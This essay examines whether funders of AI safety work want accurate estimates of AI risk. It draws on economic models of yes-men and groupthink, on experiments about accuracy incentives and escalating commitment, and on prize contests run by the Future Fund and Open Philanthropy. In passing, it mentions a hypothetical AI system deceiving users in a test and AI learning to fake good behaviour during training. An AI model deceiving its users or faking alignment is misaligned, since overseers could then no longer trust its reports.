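The calculation also assumes that a donor who gets an answer of 2% will accept it. Read literally, Niehaus's rule excludes only beliefs that the evidence has made impossible, and evidence about AI risk rarely does that. A donor could read a report that puts the risk at 2%, decide that it might be mistaken, and still believe 18.25%. Such a donor would have no reason to avoid inquiries, and might commission many without moving any money. Niehaus offers the rule only as a simple way to represent the idea that implausible beliefs are harder to hold. In practice, a donor probably finds 18.25% harder, but not impossible, to believe after reading the report.

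A funder that expects to be proved wrong in public belongs in the bottom row of the table and also faces embarrassment, so it has good reason to find its own mistakes before others do. This reasoning applies well to dated forecasts but poorly to a probability of extinction. Where the risk of being proved wrong in public is missing, prominent critics can create some of it if the funder thinks outsiders will believe them.

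Niehaus had individual givers in mind, and professional grantmakers may behave better. *Evaluation-aversion and obstacles to considering charity impact* describes an experiment in which people who imagined running a medical research centre paid more attention to effectiveness ratings than people who imagined donating to one. The choice was hypothetical, but the result suggests that holding a position of responsibility makes people less willing to indulge their own tastes. Programme staff at a large funder hold such a position, but the person who provides the money may feel more like a donor.

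### Why the truth may not reach the donor

Even if the principal donor cares only about results and wants the true figure, however unwelcome, they still have to get it from somebody.

Niehaus offers an altruistic reason why people who know that a project is failing keep quiet. Suppose a donor gives a project $100 million, hoping that it does 10 units of good per $1 million, when it actually does 3. A better project does 5, but a donor who learned both figures would be discouraged and give it only $50 million. The donation does 300 units of good if insiders keep quiet and 250 if they tell the donor the truth, so an insider who cares about the beneficiaries is right to say nothing.

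This argument is weaker if the donor has already decided how much to give away in total, because money that leaves AI safety then goes to malaria nets or something else useful. But a staff member who thinks AI is by far the most important cause will still see that as a loss, and may keep quiet about one bad programme to protect the rest.

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) gives a more ordinary reason. A manager asks a worker to investigate something and wants to reward effort, but cannot observe it. The manager can instead compare the worker's report with their own impression. If that impression is any good, this is a sensible test, because careful work tends to agree with it more often than careless work does. But a worker who can guess the manager's impression can pass the test by reporting something close to it.

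In the case of AI, a principal donor might think the risk is 15% and ask an analyst for an independent estimate. The analyst's work points to 5%, but the analyst fears that 5% will look like sloppy work and reports 10%. If the donor gives the report and their own view equal weight, they arrive at 12.5% instead of the 10% an honest report would have produced. The donor has in effect counted their own opinion twice, and feels reassured that someone else came out fairly close.

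Bénabou points out in *Groupthink* (2013) that the manager in Prendergast's model always wants to hear the truth. So a donor's sincere statement that they welcome disagreement won't help much, because the analyst can believe it and still expect the donor to take an unusual answer as a sign of poor work. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. Few foundations pay bonuses for estimates of AI risk, but an analyst's promotion and influence over large budgets also depend on what senior people think of their judgement.

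Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that companies full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, and that the real problem lies in government, where no market punishes them. Block seems to trust markets too much, since a company can do a lot of damage before it fails. But his argument also applies to foundations, which markets don't punish either.

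One apparent remedy is for the donor to keep their opinion secret. De Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013) show in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* that a manager may do better to hide what she knows from the worker assessing a project, although their reason is that sharing it can weaken the worker's incentives. An AI safety funder that has already published its view could hardly do this.

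Even staff who feel no need to impress anybody may slant their advice. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who agrees with the decision maker about which project is best but gives no weight to what the decision maker could do with the money elsewhere. For example, an AI programme officer might know that an obscure team would do better work than a famous laboratory. If the officer recommends the obscure team, the principal donor might conclude that AI safety has run out of good projects and send the money to global health. So the officer recommends the laboratory, although both the officer and the donor would have been happier with the obscure team.

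This happens when the alternative is moderately attractive. A donor with nowhere else to put the money would fund the obscure team anyway, so the officer could be candid. Funding several causes gives a funder like Coefficient Giving more reason to want accurate estimates, but having those alternatives may also give its staff more reason to recommend whatever is easiest to defend.

### Denial that spreads

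Unlike Prendergast's yes-men, who know they are distorting the truth somewhat, the people in Bénabou's own model come to believe the falsehood. Each member of a group decides whether to keep working on a joint project, and all receive the same news about it. When the news is bad, each can accept it or put it out of mind. Putting it out of mind lets people keep looking forward to success, but it also leads them to waste effort on a project they should drop.

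One person's denial can encourage or discourage another's, depending on the effects of carrying on despite bad news. If the work of people in denial still does some good, a realist can take comfort in it, which makes the truth easier to bear. If their work does harm, a realist has to face both the bad news and the damage that colleagues are about to do, so denial becomes more tempting as more colleagues are in denial. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

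When the effect is strong enough, the same group with the same news can settle into either shared realism or shared denial. This can happen if

(1 − *q*)(*θ*H − *θ*L) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*L),

where *q* is the probability of good news, *θ*H and *θ*L are the project's value after good and bad news compared with dropping it, and 1 − *α* is the share of each member's outcome that depends on the others. Suppose good news has an 80% chance, and the project is worth 1 after good news and −2 after bad. If 80% of each person's outcome depends on the others, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 1.6, so both patterns are possible. If only 20% depends on the others, the right side falls to 0.4 and the group has just one stable pattern.

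Whether both patterns can occur also depends on how much people care about hope. In the first case, if effort lowers each member's utility by 0.05 and denial itself lowers it by almost nothing, both patterns can last when the weight people give to looking forward to the result is about 23% to 45% of the weight they give to the result itself. Below that range everyone faces the truth, and above it realism cannot last.

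For an AI funder, denial can spread when the news is that the risk is far smaller than the staff believed. Each further AI grant then takes money from programmes that would save more lives, so a colleague who persists does harm. Bénabou notes that altruism can tie people's outcomes together just as shared finances do. The staff who care most about wasted money and lost lives therefore find a colleague's mistake most painful to face. This complicates the accuracy argument, because the concern for results that makes a funder want the truth can also help denial to spread.

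Other bad news is less dangerous in this respect. If a line of safety research is less promising than the staff hoped, but still better than anything else they could fund, a colleague who carries on cheerfully does some good. Denial is then self-limiting, and Bénabou would count some of the optimism as useful morale.

Bénabou expects collective delusion mostly in ventures that involve new and complex technology and usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster, and in groups whose members can't easily leave. AI safety staff can easily change employers, but much of their expertise and reputation would lose its value if the field lost its purpose. Bénabou cites research by Cheng and colleagues as evidence that insiders really do believe what suits them. It found that people who packaged mortgages for sale before the 2008 crash were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than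 property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. This suggests their optimism was sincere, because people who were only pretending would have rented.

Leaders also have a lot of influence in the model. Workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's mistakes, while a worker's misplaced enthusiasm barely affects the manager, so realism and denial both tend to spread from managers to workers. A principal donor who visibly takes bad news seriously could therefore do a lot to keep the staff realistic. The donor might still receive shaded reports of the kind Prendergast describes. Anonymous reporting could help with those, but it does little when the staff sincerely believe what they write.

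Before any bad news arrives, a group facing the harmful kind of denial is better off committing to hear critics out. Once the news arrives, everyone may prefer to ignore the person who brings it, which Bénabou calls "the curse of Cassandra". A funder that wants protection from its own denial should therefore decide how it will treat critics before it knows what they will say.

### How strong the pressures are

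Small changes in the assumptions can reverse some of these results. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a well-designed contract can get a worker to try hard and report truthfully, so Prendergast's conflict between the two is avoidable in principle. *Yes-Men and No-Men* (Kim and Ryu, 2003) finds that some people will contradict the boss to look competent if they alone know how good their information is. A donor in a community that admires independent thinking might therefore receive estimates that differ too much from their own view.

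The models show that a funder can sincerely want the truth and still avoid it or fail to hear it. They also identify circumstances that favour accuracy, such as when someone else will later publish the answer, or when the donor can judge staff by something other than whether they agree. But the models can't show how strong either pressure is at a real foundation. The 82% threshold came from invented numbers, and the models can't determine whether AI safety funders put 95% or 50% of their weight on actual results.

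## Experiments on accuracy incentives and commitment

Experimenters can measure how much people want the truth by giving them an extra reason to be accurate and seeing how much their answers change. The subjects have mostly been students and survey respondents, with a few aid officials and charity donors. The results apply to an AI safety funder only to the extent that its situation resembles theirs.

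### Paying for correct answers

In American surveys, supporters of the president's party often describe the economy as healthier than its opponents do. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested how much of that gap reflects real differences in belief. In 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president, they asked representative samples of Americans to estimate figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. A randomly chosen group earned $1 in 2004 or $2 in 2008 for each correct answer.

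Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were wrong in the direction that suited their own party, and 28.1% were wrong in the other direction. The difference, 11.5 percentage points, measures the bias. A payment of a dollar or two cut it by almost half, to 6.1 points. This drop of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly the whole bias.

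Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also found that small payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers. They paid people for answering "don't know" as well as for correct answers, and found that Americans often recognise when they don't know. A funder's budget needs a figure, but its staff could say they don't know before anyone settles on one.

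Payment gave the respondents no new information, so if it changed their answers, they must already have known a less flattering answer or been able to work one out once they had a reason to. Prior and colleagues think many partisans treat factual questions as a chance to support their party. Other political scientists disagree, and *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes later research which concluded that the two sides really do believe different things. Both accounts could be partly right, since payment left about half the bias in place.

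Which account is right matters a lot at a foundation. Making it clear that accuracy counts may lead an analyst who says 15% but privately thinks 5% to give the lower figure, but no reward will change the answer of an analyst who sincerely believes 15%.

Even a partial correction would greatly reduce waste. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, where the true risk is 5%, a funder that lowered its estimate from 15% to 10% would halve its error and cut its waste by 57%.

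But it isn't clear that a funder would get even half. In the unpaid group, the people who knew most about politics were the most biased. With incentives, they were no more biased than anyone else, while the least knowledgeable were unaffected. Prior and colleagues had predicted this, because well-informed partisans have strong loyalties but also know the facts, and can report them when they have a reason to. Staff at an AI funder are certainly well informed, but nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so an incentive can't work by getting them to admit it. It could only make them weigh the evidence more evenly.

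The wording of the questions may matter too. Half of the 2008 sample saw questions that named President Bush, and for them the incentives worked only about half as well, though that difference could easily be chance. If it is real, it is a problem for funders, because their staff can hardly think about AI risk without being reminded of what they work on.

Experiments with news headlines gave similar results. Across four experiments, 3,364 Americans judged whether headlines were true, and some could earn up to a dollar for getting them right. In the first experiment, unpaid participants accepted on average 1.9 more headlines that suited their own side than headlines that suited the other. Payment reduced the gap to 1.3, mostly because people accepted more true headlines that suited the other side. Unpaid participants rated 38% of these as true, compared with 52% for paid participants.

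The second experiment added a competing reward. Some participants were paid first for identifying headlines their own side would like, and then for saying which headlines were true. They were worse at telling true from false than people paid only for accuracy, and not measurably better than people paid nothing. A programme officer whose estimate has to be correct and also please colleagues and grantees is in much the same position.

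### Accuracy for someone else's benefit

Participants in these experiments earn the reward for their own accurate answers, whereas nearly all the benefit of a foundation's accurate estimate of AI risk goes to people its staff will never meet.

The 2008 survey included a group whose situation was more like that. Instead of money, these respondents got a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers, and that accurate answers would be most helpful to the researchers. These are the results for questions that did not mention Bush:

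| | Errors that suit own party | Correct answers | Errors that suit the other party | Bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

The appeal reduced bias as much as the money did. This gives some support to the accuracy argument, which depends on people correcting their own bias because accuracy is useful to somebody else. But the message also promised respondents a summary of how many answers they got right, so some of them may have been trying to get a good score rather than to help others.

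The appeal also barely changed the share of correct answers, and some of the errors now went in the opposite direction. A pollster can average over hundreds of people, so that opposite errors cancel out. But a funder acts on one estimate of AI risk, and after an appeal like this that estimate might be as far from the truth as before, though no longer in a predictable direction.

The headline researchers also tested an unpaid message. It said that most people value accuracy, that sharing false stories hurts one's reputation, and that participants would get feedback on their score. Those who read it accepted 44% of the true stories that suited the other side, compared with 35% for those who got no message and 49% for those who were paid. But the message had no clear effect on overall partisan bias. Unpaid reasons to be accurate therefore seem to work, although less reliably than the 2008 survey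 alone suggests.

### Errors that a large reward does not fix

A funder deciding where to put $100 million might try much harder than someone offered a reward of one or two dollars. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether very large rewards improve people's reasoning. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, then two more for a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income.

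One of the problems concerns breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of 40-year-old women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't. Among 10,000 women, 80 will have cancer and test positive, and about 950 will test positive without having cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has about an 8% chance of having cancer. Most people give a much higher figure because they pay too little attention to how rare the disease is. When the students got such problems as percentages, only 11% of their answers were within five points of the correct one.

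Students spent about 40% longer on the problems when offered the large bonus instead of the small one, but their answers improved significantly in only one of the six types of task, short puzzles in which an obvious answer comes to mind and is wrong. For the other five, the data rule out large improvements. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between 40% and 90% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Sixty-eight researchers who tried to predict the results overestimated the effect, expecting the large bonus to improve performance by an average of 25% over the small one.

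The students had no reason to prefer one answer to another, so the experiment provides little evidence about confirmation pressure. But it shows a different weakness in the accuracy argument. A funder may badly want the right figure and still not know how to reach it.

Estimating AI risk involves problems much like the mammogram one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% estimate that advanced AI systems will be dangerous, and then learns that a current system has deceived its users in a test. Suppose the analyst would have given that result an 80% chance if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. The estimate should rise to about 9.5%. An analyst who forgets the initial 5% could easily say 67% or 80%. If the analyst already works for an AI safety funder, that error would look like motivated reasoning, but paying the analyst more to be accurate probably wouldn't fix it.

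The error could also strengthen the effect of confirmation pressure. People tend to check an answer less carefully if they like it, so a funder might catch the mistakes that make AI look safe and miss the ones that make it look dangerous. The Nairobi experiment could not detect this because its students had no preferred answers.

### When the answer comes late or never

The survey respondents expected to see their scores at the end. But a funder may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right, and it will never learn whether its estimate of extinction risk was accurate.

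Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, tested whether expecting to learn the truth changes how people respond to information that bears on their self-image. Participants who expected never to learn the truth gave good news more weight than bad. Those who expected to learn it immediately gave both equal weight. This result is close to Niehaus's prediction that donors will believe the best about things they never observe.

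Batmanov and Grigoryeva reanalysed Drobner's data and reproduced every table and figure, so a mistake in the calculations is unlikely. They didn't repeat the experiment with new people, however, and they note that small samples can make such results sensitive to the choice of analysis.

The bias may return when people have to wait longer for the true answer. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy gave people imperfect signals about how they ranked on a test related to IQ. People updated their beliefs differently in response to favourable and unfavourable signals, even though they would be told their true rank four weeks later.

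If these results hold up, they weaken the hope, based on Niehaus's model, that donors will face the truth early if they know it will come out later. If four weeks is already too long to wait, knowing that a forecast about AI will be checked in 2030 can't do much to keep anyone's beliefs accurate in 2026. A funder could shorten the wait by breaking long forecasts into questions that can be answered within weeks or months. That would help with predictions about what AI systems can do, but not with estimates of the probability of extinction.

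The subjects, however, were judging their own ability. An analyst at a foundation is judging a fact about the world, and may care less about being right than a student cares about being clever. But someone who has spent ten years on AI safety may feel about a lower estimate of the risk much as a student feels about a bad exam result.

Drobner also found that people protected their self-image after the fact by changing how much they said the ability in question mattered to them, depending on whether the news was good or bad. A funder could similarly decide, after a forecast fails, that its grants never depended on that forecast. Karnofsky's defence of his AI forecasts would be open to this suspicion if he had not published his reasoning in 2016.

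### Remembering the bad news

People who accept bad news may not keep believing it. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) found that positive feedback has a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback fades. People also recalled negative feedback less accurately. Incentives for accuracy reduced this bias, which suggests that people could still retrieve at least some of the negative feedback when they had a reason to.

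In an experiment by Conlon, participants had a number of experiences and then chose which of them to think about again. Those choices had a large effect on what they could recall a week later. Only after that did they get an incentive to form accurate beliefs about the whole set, and it didn't help, because they took their memories at face value and did not allow for having dwelt on some experiences more than others. Many had preferred thinking about the good experiences, though participants hadn't been trying to fool themselves.

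Foundations often remember their grants this way. They retell the story of a successful early grant in annual letters, interviews and job advertisements, but discuss a grant that achieved nothing at only one meeting. Suppose a funder made 20 grants, of which six worked well, and five years later its staff can recall five of the successes and four of the other 14. Even if they count honestly, they will estimate a success rate of 56% when it was really 30%. Rewarding them for accuracy at that point can't make them recall the 11 grants they have forgotten. A list of all 20, with what the staff expected of each grant when they made it, would help much more.

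People can remain overconfident despite repeated feedback. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers who competed repeatedly in a tournament with strong incentives and learned their results each time. The managers still made overconfident predictions and remembered their past results as better than they were. Managers with more flattering memories tended to be more overconfident, though a field study can't prove that the memories caused the overconfidence. A foundation's staff usually have neither such strong personal incentives nor such regular, unambiguous feedback.

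### People who chose the failing course

The subjects in the experiments so far had only their self-image or their party to defend. A funder also has past decisions to defend. For half a century, psychologists have studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it oneself.

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the classic experiment. Business students played an executive who divides a company's research money between two divisions. Some chose which division would get the first round of funding, and others learned that somebody else had chosen. All then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided a second round. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it more money than any other group gave the chosen division, including students who had inherited the same failing choice and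 seen the same figures.

Some of that difference could come from honest opinion rather than self-justification. Students who chose a division presumably thought it the better one, while many of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other. Suppose everyone would give $13 million to the division they prefer and $7 million to the other. The students who had chosen would give their division $13 million. If half of the students who inherited a choice agreed with it, that group would give the chosen division $10 million on average. But an honest difference of opinion should also appear when the division does well, and in Staw's experiment the extra money went mainly to failing choices.

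Later experimenters have varied the design many times. A 2012 meta-analysis of such studies by Sleesman and colleagues found that being personally responsible for the original decision tends to increase commitment to it, as does having already put money into it.

The same ambiguity affects any attempt to judge a real funder. The people who recommend AI safety grants mostly chose the field because they found the arguments convincing. If they want to keep funding a project after a disappointing result, they may be defending their past choice, or they may have good reasons that an outsider lacks. Comparing them with colleagues who took over the same grants and know the projects equally well could help distinguish the two explanations.

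Staw's result suggests that someone other than the officer who made the first grant should decide whether to renew it. That conflicts with Berger's wish for staff to take full ownership of a problem, and it loses some of what the first officer has learned. It also doesn't help if the whole organisation feels responsible for the original choice of cause.

In one respect, escalation would be easier to fall into at a foundation than in the laboratory. Staw's students could see from the figures that their division was failing, and they put more money in anyway. AI safety grants rarely come with figures like that, so a grant officer may never have to notice that a programme has failed.

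### Having to justify a judgement

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on whether people judge better when they have to explain themselves, and found that they often don't. Accountability is most likely to help when people learn that they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion, and when they don't know what their audience thinks. They also need to expect the audience to judge how they reached their conclusion and not just the conclusion itself.

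People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards that view, much as the workers do in Prendergast's model of yes-men. When people have already committed to a decision, having to explain it mostly leads them to think up better defences of it.

A funder with well-known views on AI fails two of these conditions. Its analysts know roughly what the principal donor and senior staff believe, and most of them formed an opinion about AI risk before they applied for the job. The remaining condition is easier to meet, because nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against the outcome, which leaves reviewers little choice but to examine the reasoning. They could check whether the analyst looked for the best case for a low estimate, or wrote down in advance what evidence would change the figure.

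A funder could get closer to the other two conditions by commissioning estimates from people who don't know who will read them. For example, it could ask economists with no history in AI safety to assess the risk, tell them at the start that a panel will examine their methods, and withhold its name until they finish. This would be awkward to arrange because few organisations would pay for such a study, and the economists might guess who the funder is. But guessing the donor's opinion would be less useful to them.

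### Aid officials and donors

Few experiments have tested people with jobs like those of programme staff. The most relevant is *Biased Policy Professionals*, in which Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. Although these organisations have an explicit mission to use evidence impartially, sunk costs influenced the staff's decisions, as did whether a choice was framed as a gain or a loss. The staff also interpreted data less accurately when the correct reading conflicted with their political views. In a further experiment, letting staff discuss a problem together reduced some of these biases.

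Caring about evidence does not make someone immune to bias. The result for discussion is more encouraging, but it may depend on who takes part. Aid agencies employ people with quite varied politics, but at an organisation where nearly everyone already thinks AI very dangerous, discussion might correct careless arithmetic without challenging the shared assumptions.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville examined how people who work on development programmes respond to new evidence about whether the programmes work. The policymakers gave more weight to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

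Even a small imbalance of this kind adds up. Suppose a programme officer correctly thinks a kind of grant does 10 units of good, then reads ten evaluations. By chance, half are 4 units above the officer's current estimate and half are 4 units below. If the officer moves 30% of the way towards each good result but only 20% towards each bad one, each pair of evaluations raises the estimate by 0.4 units. After ten evaluations the officer thinks this kind of grant does 12 units of good, although the evidence was balanced, and commissioning more evaluations would increase the error.

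Unlike both groups of officials, the people studied in Karlan and Wood's *The Effect of Effectiveness* were spending their own money. The paper tested fundraising letters from the charity Freedom from Hunger. Every letter told the story of someone the charity had helped, and some also described scientific evidence that its programmes worked. The evidence made no difference to donations over the whole sample. But among recent donors, those who had made large gifts in the past became more likely to give again when they saw the evidence, and those who had made small gifts became less likely to.

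Karlan and Wood's explanation is that large donors care more about results, while small donors care more about the feeling of giving, which talk of evidence can spoil. If this pattern held for people who give away hundreds of millions of dollars, it would support the accuracy argument. But that is a long way to extrapolate from a mailing list, and the letters contained only good news. A donor who responds to evidence that a charity works might respond quite differently to evidence that it doesn't. Testing this would require sending large donors a report that a programme they had funded had failed, and counting how many moved their money.

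## Prizes and paid reviews that invite criticism

Open Philanthropy paid outside experts to criticise its reports on AI, and both it and the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change their estimates of AI risk. GiveWell ran a similar contest about global health, which is a useful comparison because GiveWell published how it expected the criticism to affect its spending.

A funder could make an offer like this just to look open-minded, so the terms matter, and so does how the funder responds to good criticism.

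### The Future Fund's offer

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) explained that the fund's staff thought outsiders had not examined its assumptions closely enough. The staff strongly suspected that at least one of three things was true: AI was a "misguided sideshow", it deserved even more attention, or the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem. They said that finding out would change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

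| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses much of its future potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | (no prize) |

The estimates were those of Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, and not necessarily those of his colleagues or the donors. The fund also promised at least six smaller prizes, worth at least $195,000 in total, even if nobody changed any of the estimates.

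Beckstead and colleagues reserved the big prizes for big changes because these would have clearer consequences for their work and be easier to recognise. That fits the earlier arithmetic, in which only large errors do a funder much harm.

The thresholds were harder to reach with alarming arguments than with reassuring ones, probably by accident. An argument had to multiply the odds of catastrophe by about 3 to move an estimate from 15% to 35%, but divide them by only 2.3 to move it to 7%. The gap was wider for the $1.5 million prize, which required the odds to rise 17-fold or fall to about a sixth. If Beckstead's 15% was unbiased and was going to end up at either 7% or 35%, it had a 71% chance of ending up at 7%, so a fair contest would have paid sceptics more often than alarmists.

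The fund planned an independent check on its judging. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would choose a panel of superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, to review some of the entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused someone a large prize, the fund would pay that person $200,000 or more. Beckstead and colleagues explained that entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit it if the spending turned out to be a mistake.

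Few funders describe confirmation pressure so plainly, or offer money to counter it. The fund also committed itself before it knew what the critics would say, in line with Bénabou's model. But the superforecasters controlled only the prizes, not the fund's estimates or grants, and they would see only entries that other people had upvoted or nominated.

The other terms were less impressive. The fund did not plan to read every entry or explain why it had ignored one. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that this would put off unknown writers, and that half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had attracted almost no attention on the EA Forum. Another commenter, Linch, thought three months was too short for anyone who didn't already have a counterargument in mind.

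A third commenter, weeatquince, objected that the best arguments might be out of scope. The large prizes covered the probability of catastrophe and the date of AGI, but not whether money can reduce the risk. Proof that AI safety grants achieve nothing would not have qualified for the $500,000 prize, even though it would have given the fund a better reason to redirect its money than an argument that moved its estimate to 7%.

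FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the deadline. Beckstead, who had resigned with the rest of the team, added a note saying the prizes would very probably never be paid. It is therefore unknown whether the fund would have honoured an unwelcome verdict.

### Reviews that had already failed to persuade

The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that the best critics would enter. Open Philanthropy had already commissioned expert reviews of several reports that Beckstead relied on. Some of the reviews were quite negative, and nostalgebraist wanted to know why they hadn't changed anyone's mind.

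Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy wrote two of these reports. One estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, based on very general considerations such as how long researchers had already tried to build it. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought the figure far too precise for such vague inputs. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, was uncomfortable with using a single probability at all.

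The economist Robin Hanson made the criticism that mattered most for Open Philanthropy's budget. He trusted a model this simple less for estimating the chance that AGI arrives early, which was the report's main product, than for estimating the median arrival date. Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance by 2036 was the kind of figure Hanson distrusted. Forecasts with the same median can give very different chances of an early arrival. Suppose two forecasts made in 2020 both have a median of 2080. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, the chance by 2036 is about 17%. If the dates instead follow a bell curve around 2080 with a standard deviation of 25 years, the chance is about 4%.

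Davidson's other report was about whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. Five reviewers read the final version. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later helped write the Future Fund's announcement, and the forecaster Ege Erdil found little to disagree with. The other three were academic economists. Paul Gaggl accepted that such growth could happen but doubted it would last, Ben Jones thought it "very unlikely" by 2100, and Dietrich Vollrath put the probability at around zero.

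With only five people, this split could be chance. Economists may also trust historical growth rates too much, or AI forecasters may expect too much of AI. A funder can't tell which explanation is right by counting reviewers, but it should at least notice that its report persuaded the people who already shared its interests.

Davidson answered nostalgebraist in the same discussion. He had published a response to every review, and he pointed out that Hájek, Strasser and Halpern mostly objected to his precision, without saying that his estimate was too high or too low. Halpern had called the report the most serious attempt of its kind he had seen. Davidson accepted that Jones and Vollrath gave much lower probabilities, but he disagreed and had explained why. This is a decent defence, since a funder has to set a budget anyway.

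In an essay that nostalgebraist quotes, Karnofsky wrote that his "most important century" hypothesis, which gives AI a central role in making this century important, seemed to have survived the reviews. He also wrote that he believed it more strongly after examining the subject in more detail.

Surviving criticism is evidence for a hypothesis, so a funder can reasonably become more confident after a review, though this may sound like motivated reasoning. Suppose a funder puts a risk at 20% and thinks there is a 30% chance that reviewers will find a flaw serious enough to cut the estimate to 10%. If they look hard and find no such flaw, the estimate should rise to about 24%. But some of Open Philanthropy's reviewers believed they had found serious flaws, and the people who judged whether the hypothesis had survived already believed it.

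The timing of the reviews may not have helped either. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that Open Philanthropy collected much of its expert review in a slow "last mile" before publication. By then an author has usually spent a year or more on the argument and, if Lerner and Tetlock are right, is more likely to defend it than rethink it.

People who thought the danger was greater objected to Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, also written for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into premises, gave each a probability, and estimated the risk at about 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this approach the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Six steps that each sound fairly likely, at 60%, have a combined probability of less than 5%, so adding enough steps can make a danger look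 small.

The same commenter recalled that Nate Soares of MIRI was one of Carlsmith's reviewers. If so, Open Philanthropy sought criticism from people who thought its estimate was much too low, as well as from people who thought it was too high. Beckstead said that the reviews of Carlsmith's report had helped him to varying degrees, but that none would have won a large prize, meaning that none had moved him anywhere near as far as 7% or 35%.

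### Open Philanthropy's own contest

Open Philanthropy took over the Future Fund's idea in March 2023 with much smaller prizes. It asked for essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. The six prizes totaled $225,000, not much more than the minimum the Future Fund had promised to pay.

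Unlike the earlier prize, Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest had no thresholds. Staff would score each essay from 0 to 10 on how far it changed a judge's beliefs (67% of the total) and how well it clarified the underlying concepts (33%), so an essay could win without changing anyone's estimate much. The panel stayed anonymous so that entrants would not write for one person's opinions, and it included staff from the global health side of the organisation. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) gave the range of the judges' own estimates, about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for catastrophe.

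This was fairer than the Future Fund's plan in one respect, because a judge had to score every good-faith entry. But Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* specified blind grading only for the first round, which just screened out unserious entries. They also disqualified anything that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill" of the sponsor. That clause was odd in a contest for critics, though a lawyer presumably added it out of habit, and nothing suggests that the judges ever used it.

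Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winners, all of whom gave reasons to be less worried or to expect AI later:

| Prize | Winner | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Interest rates suggest that financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
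| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | By default, AI has less than a 1% chance of learning to fake good behaviour during training |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable classes of past events can supply a starting estimate of AI risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | Training AI to imitate people is probably safe |
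| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Allowing properly for uncertainty makes the risk look lower |

Readers criticized several of the choices. Bates had combined survey answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to high estimates than an ordinary average does. For three people who say 1%, 10% and 50%, the ordinary average is 20%, while Bates's method gives 9%. One critic thought the headline figure should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the method, saying it had worked best in past forecasting, but thought Bates had made a worse mistake by treating the steps towards catastrophe as independent.

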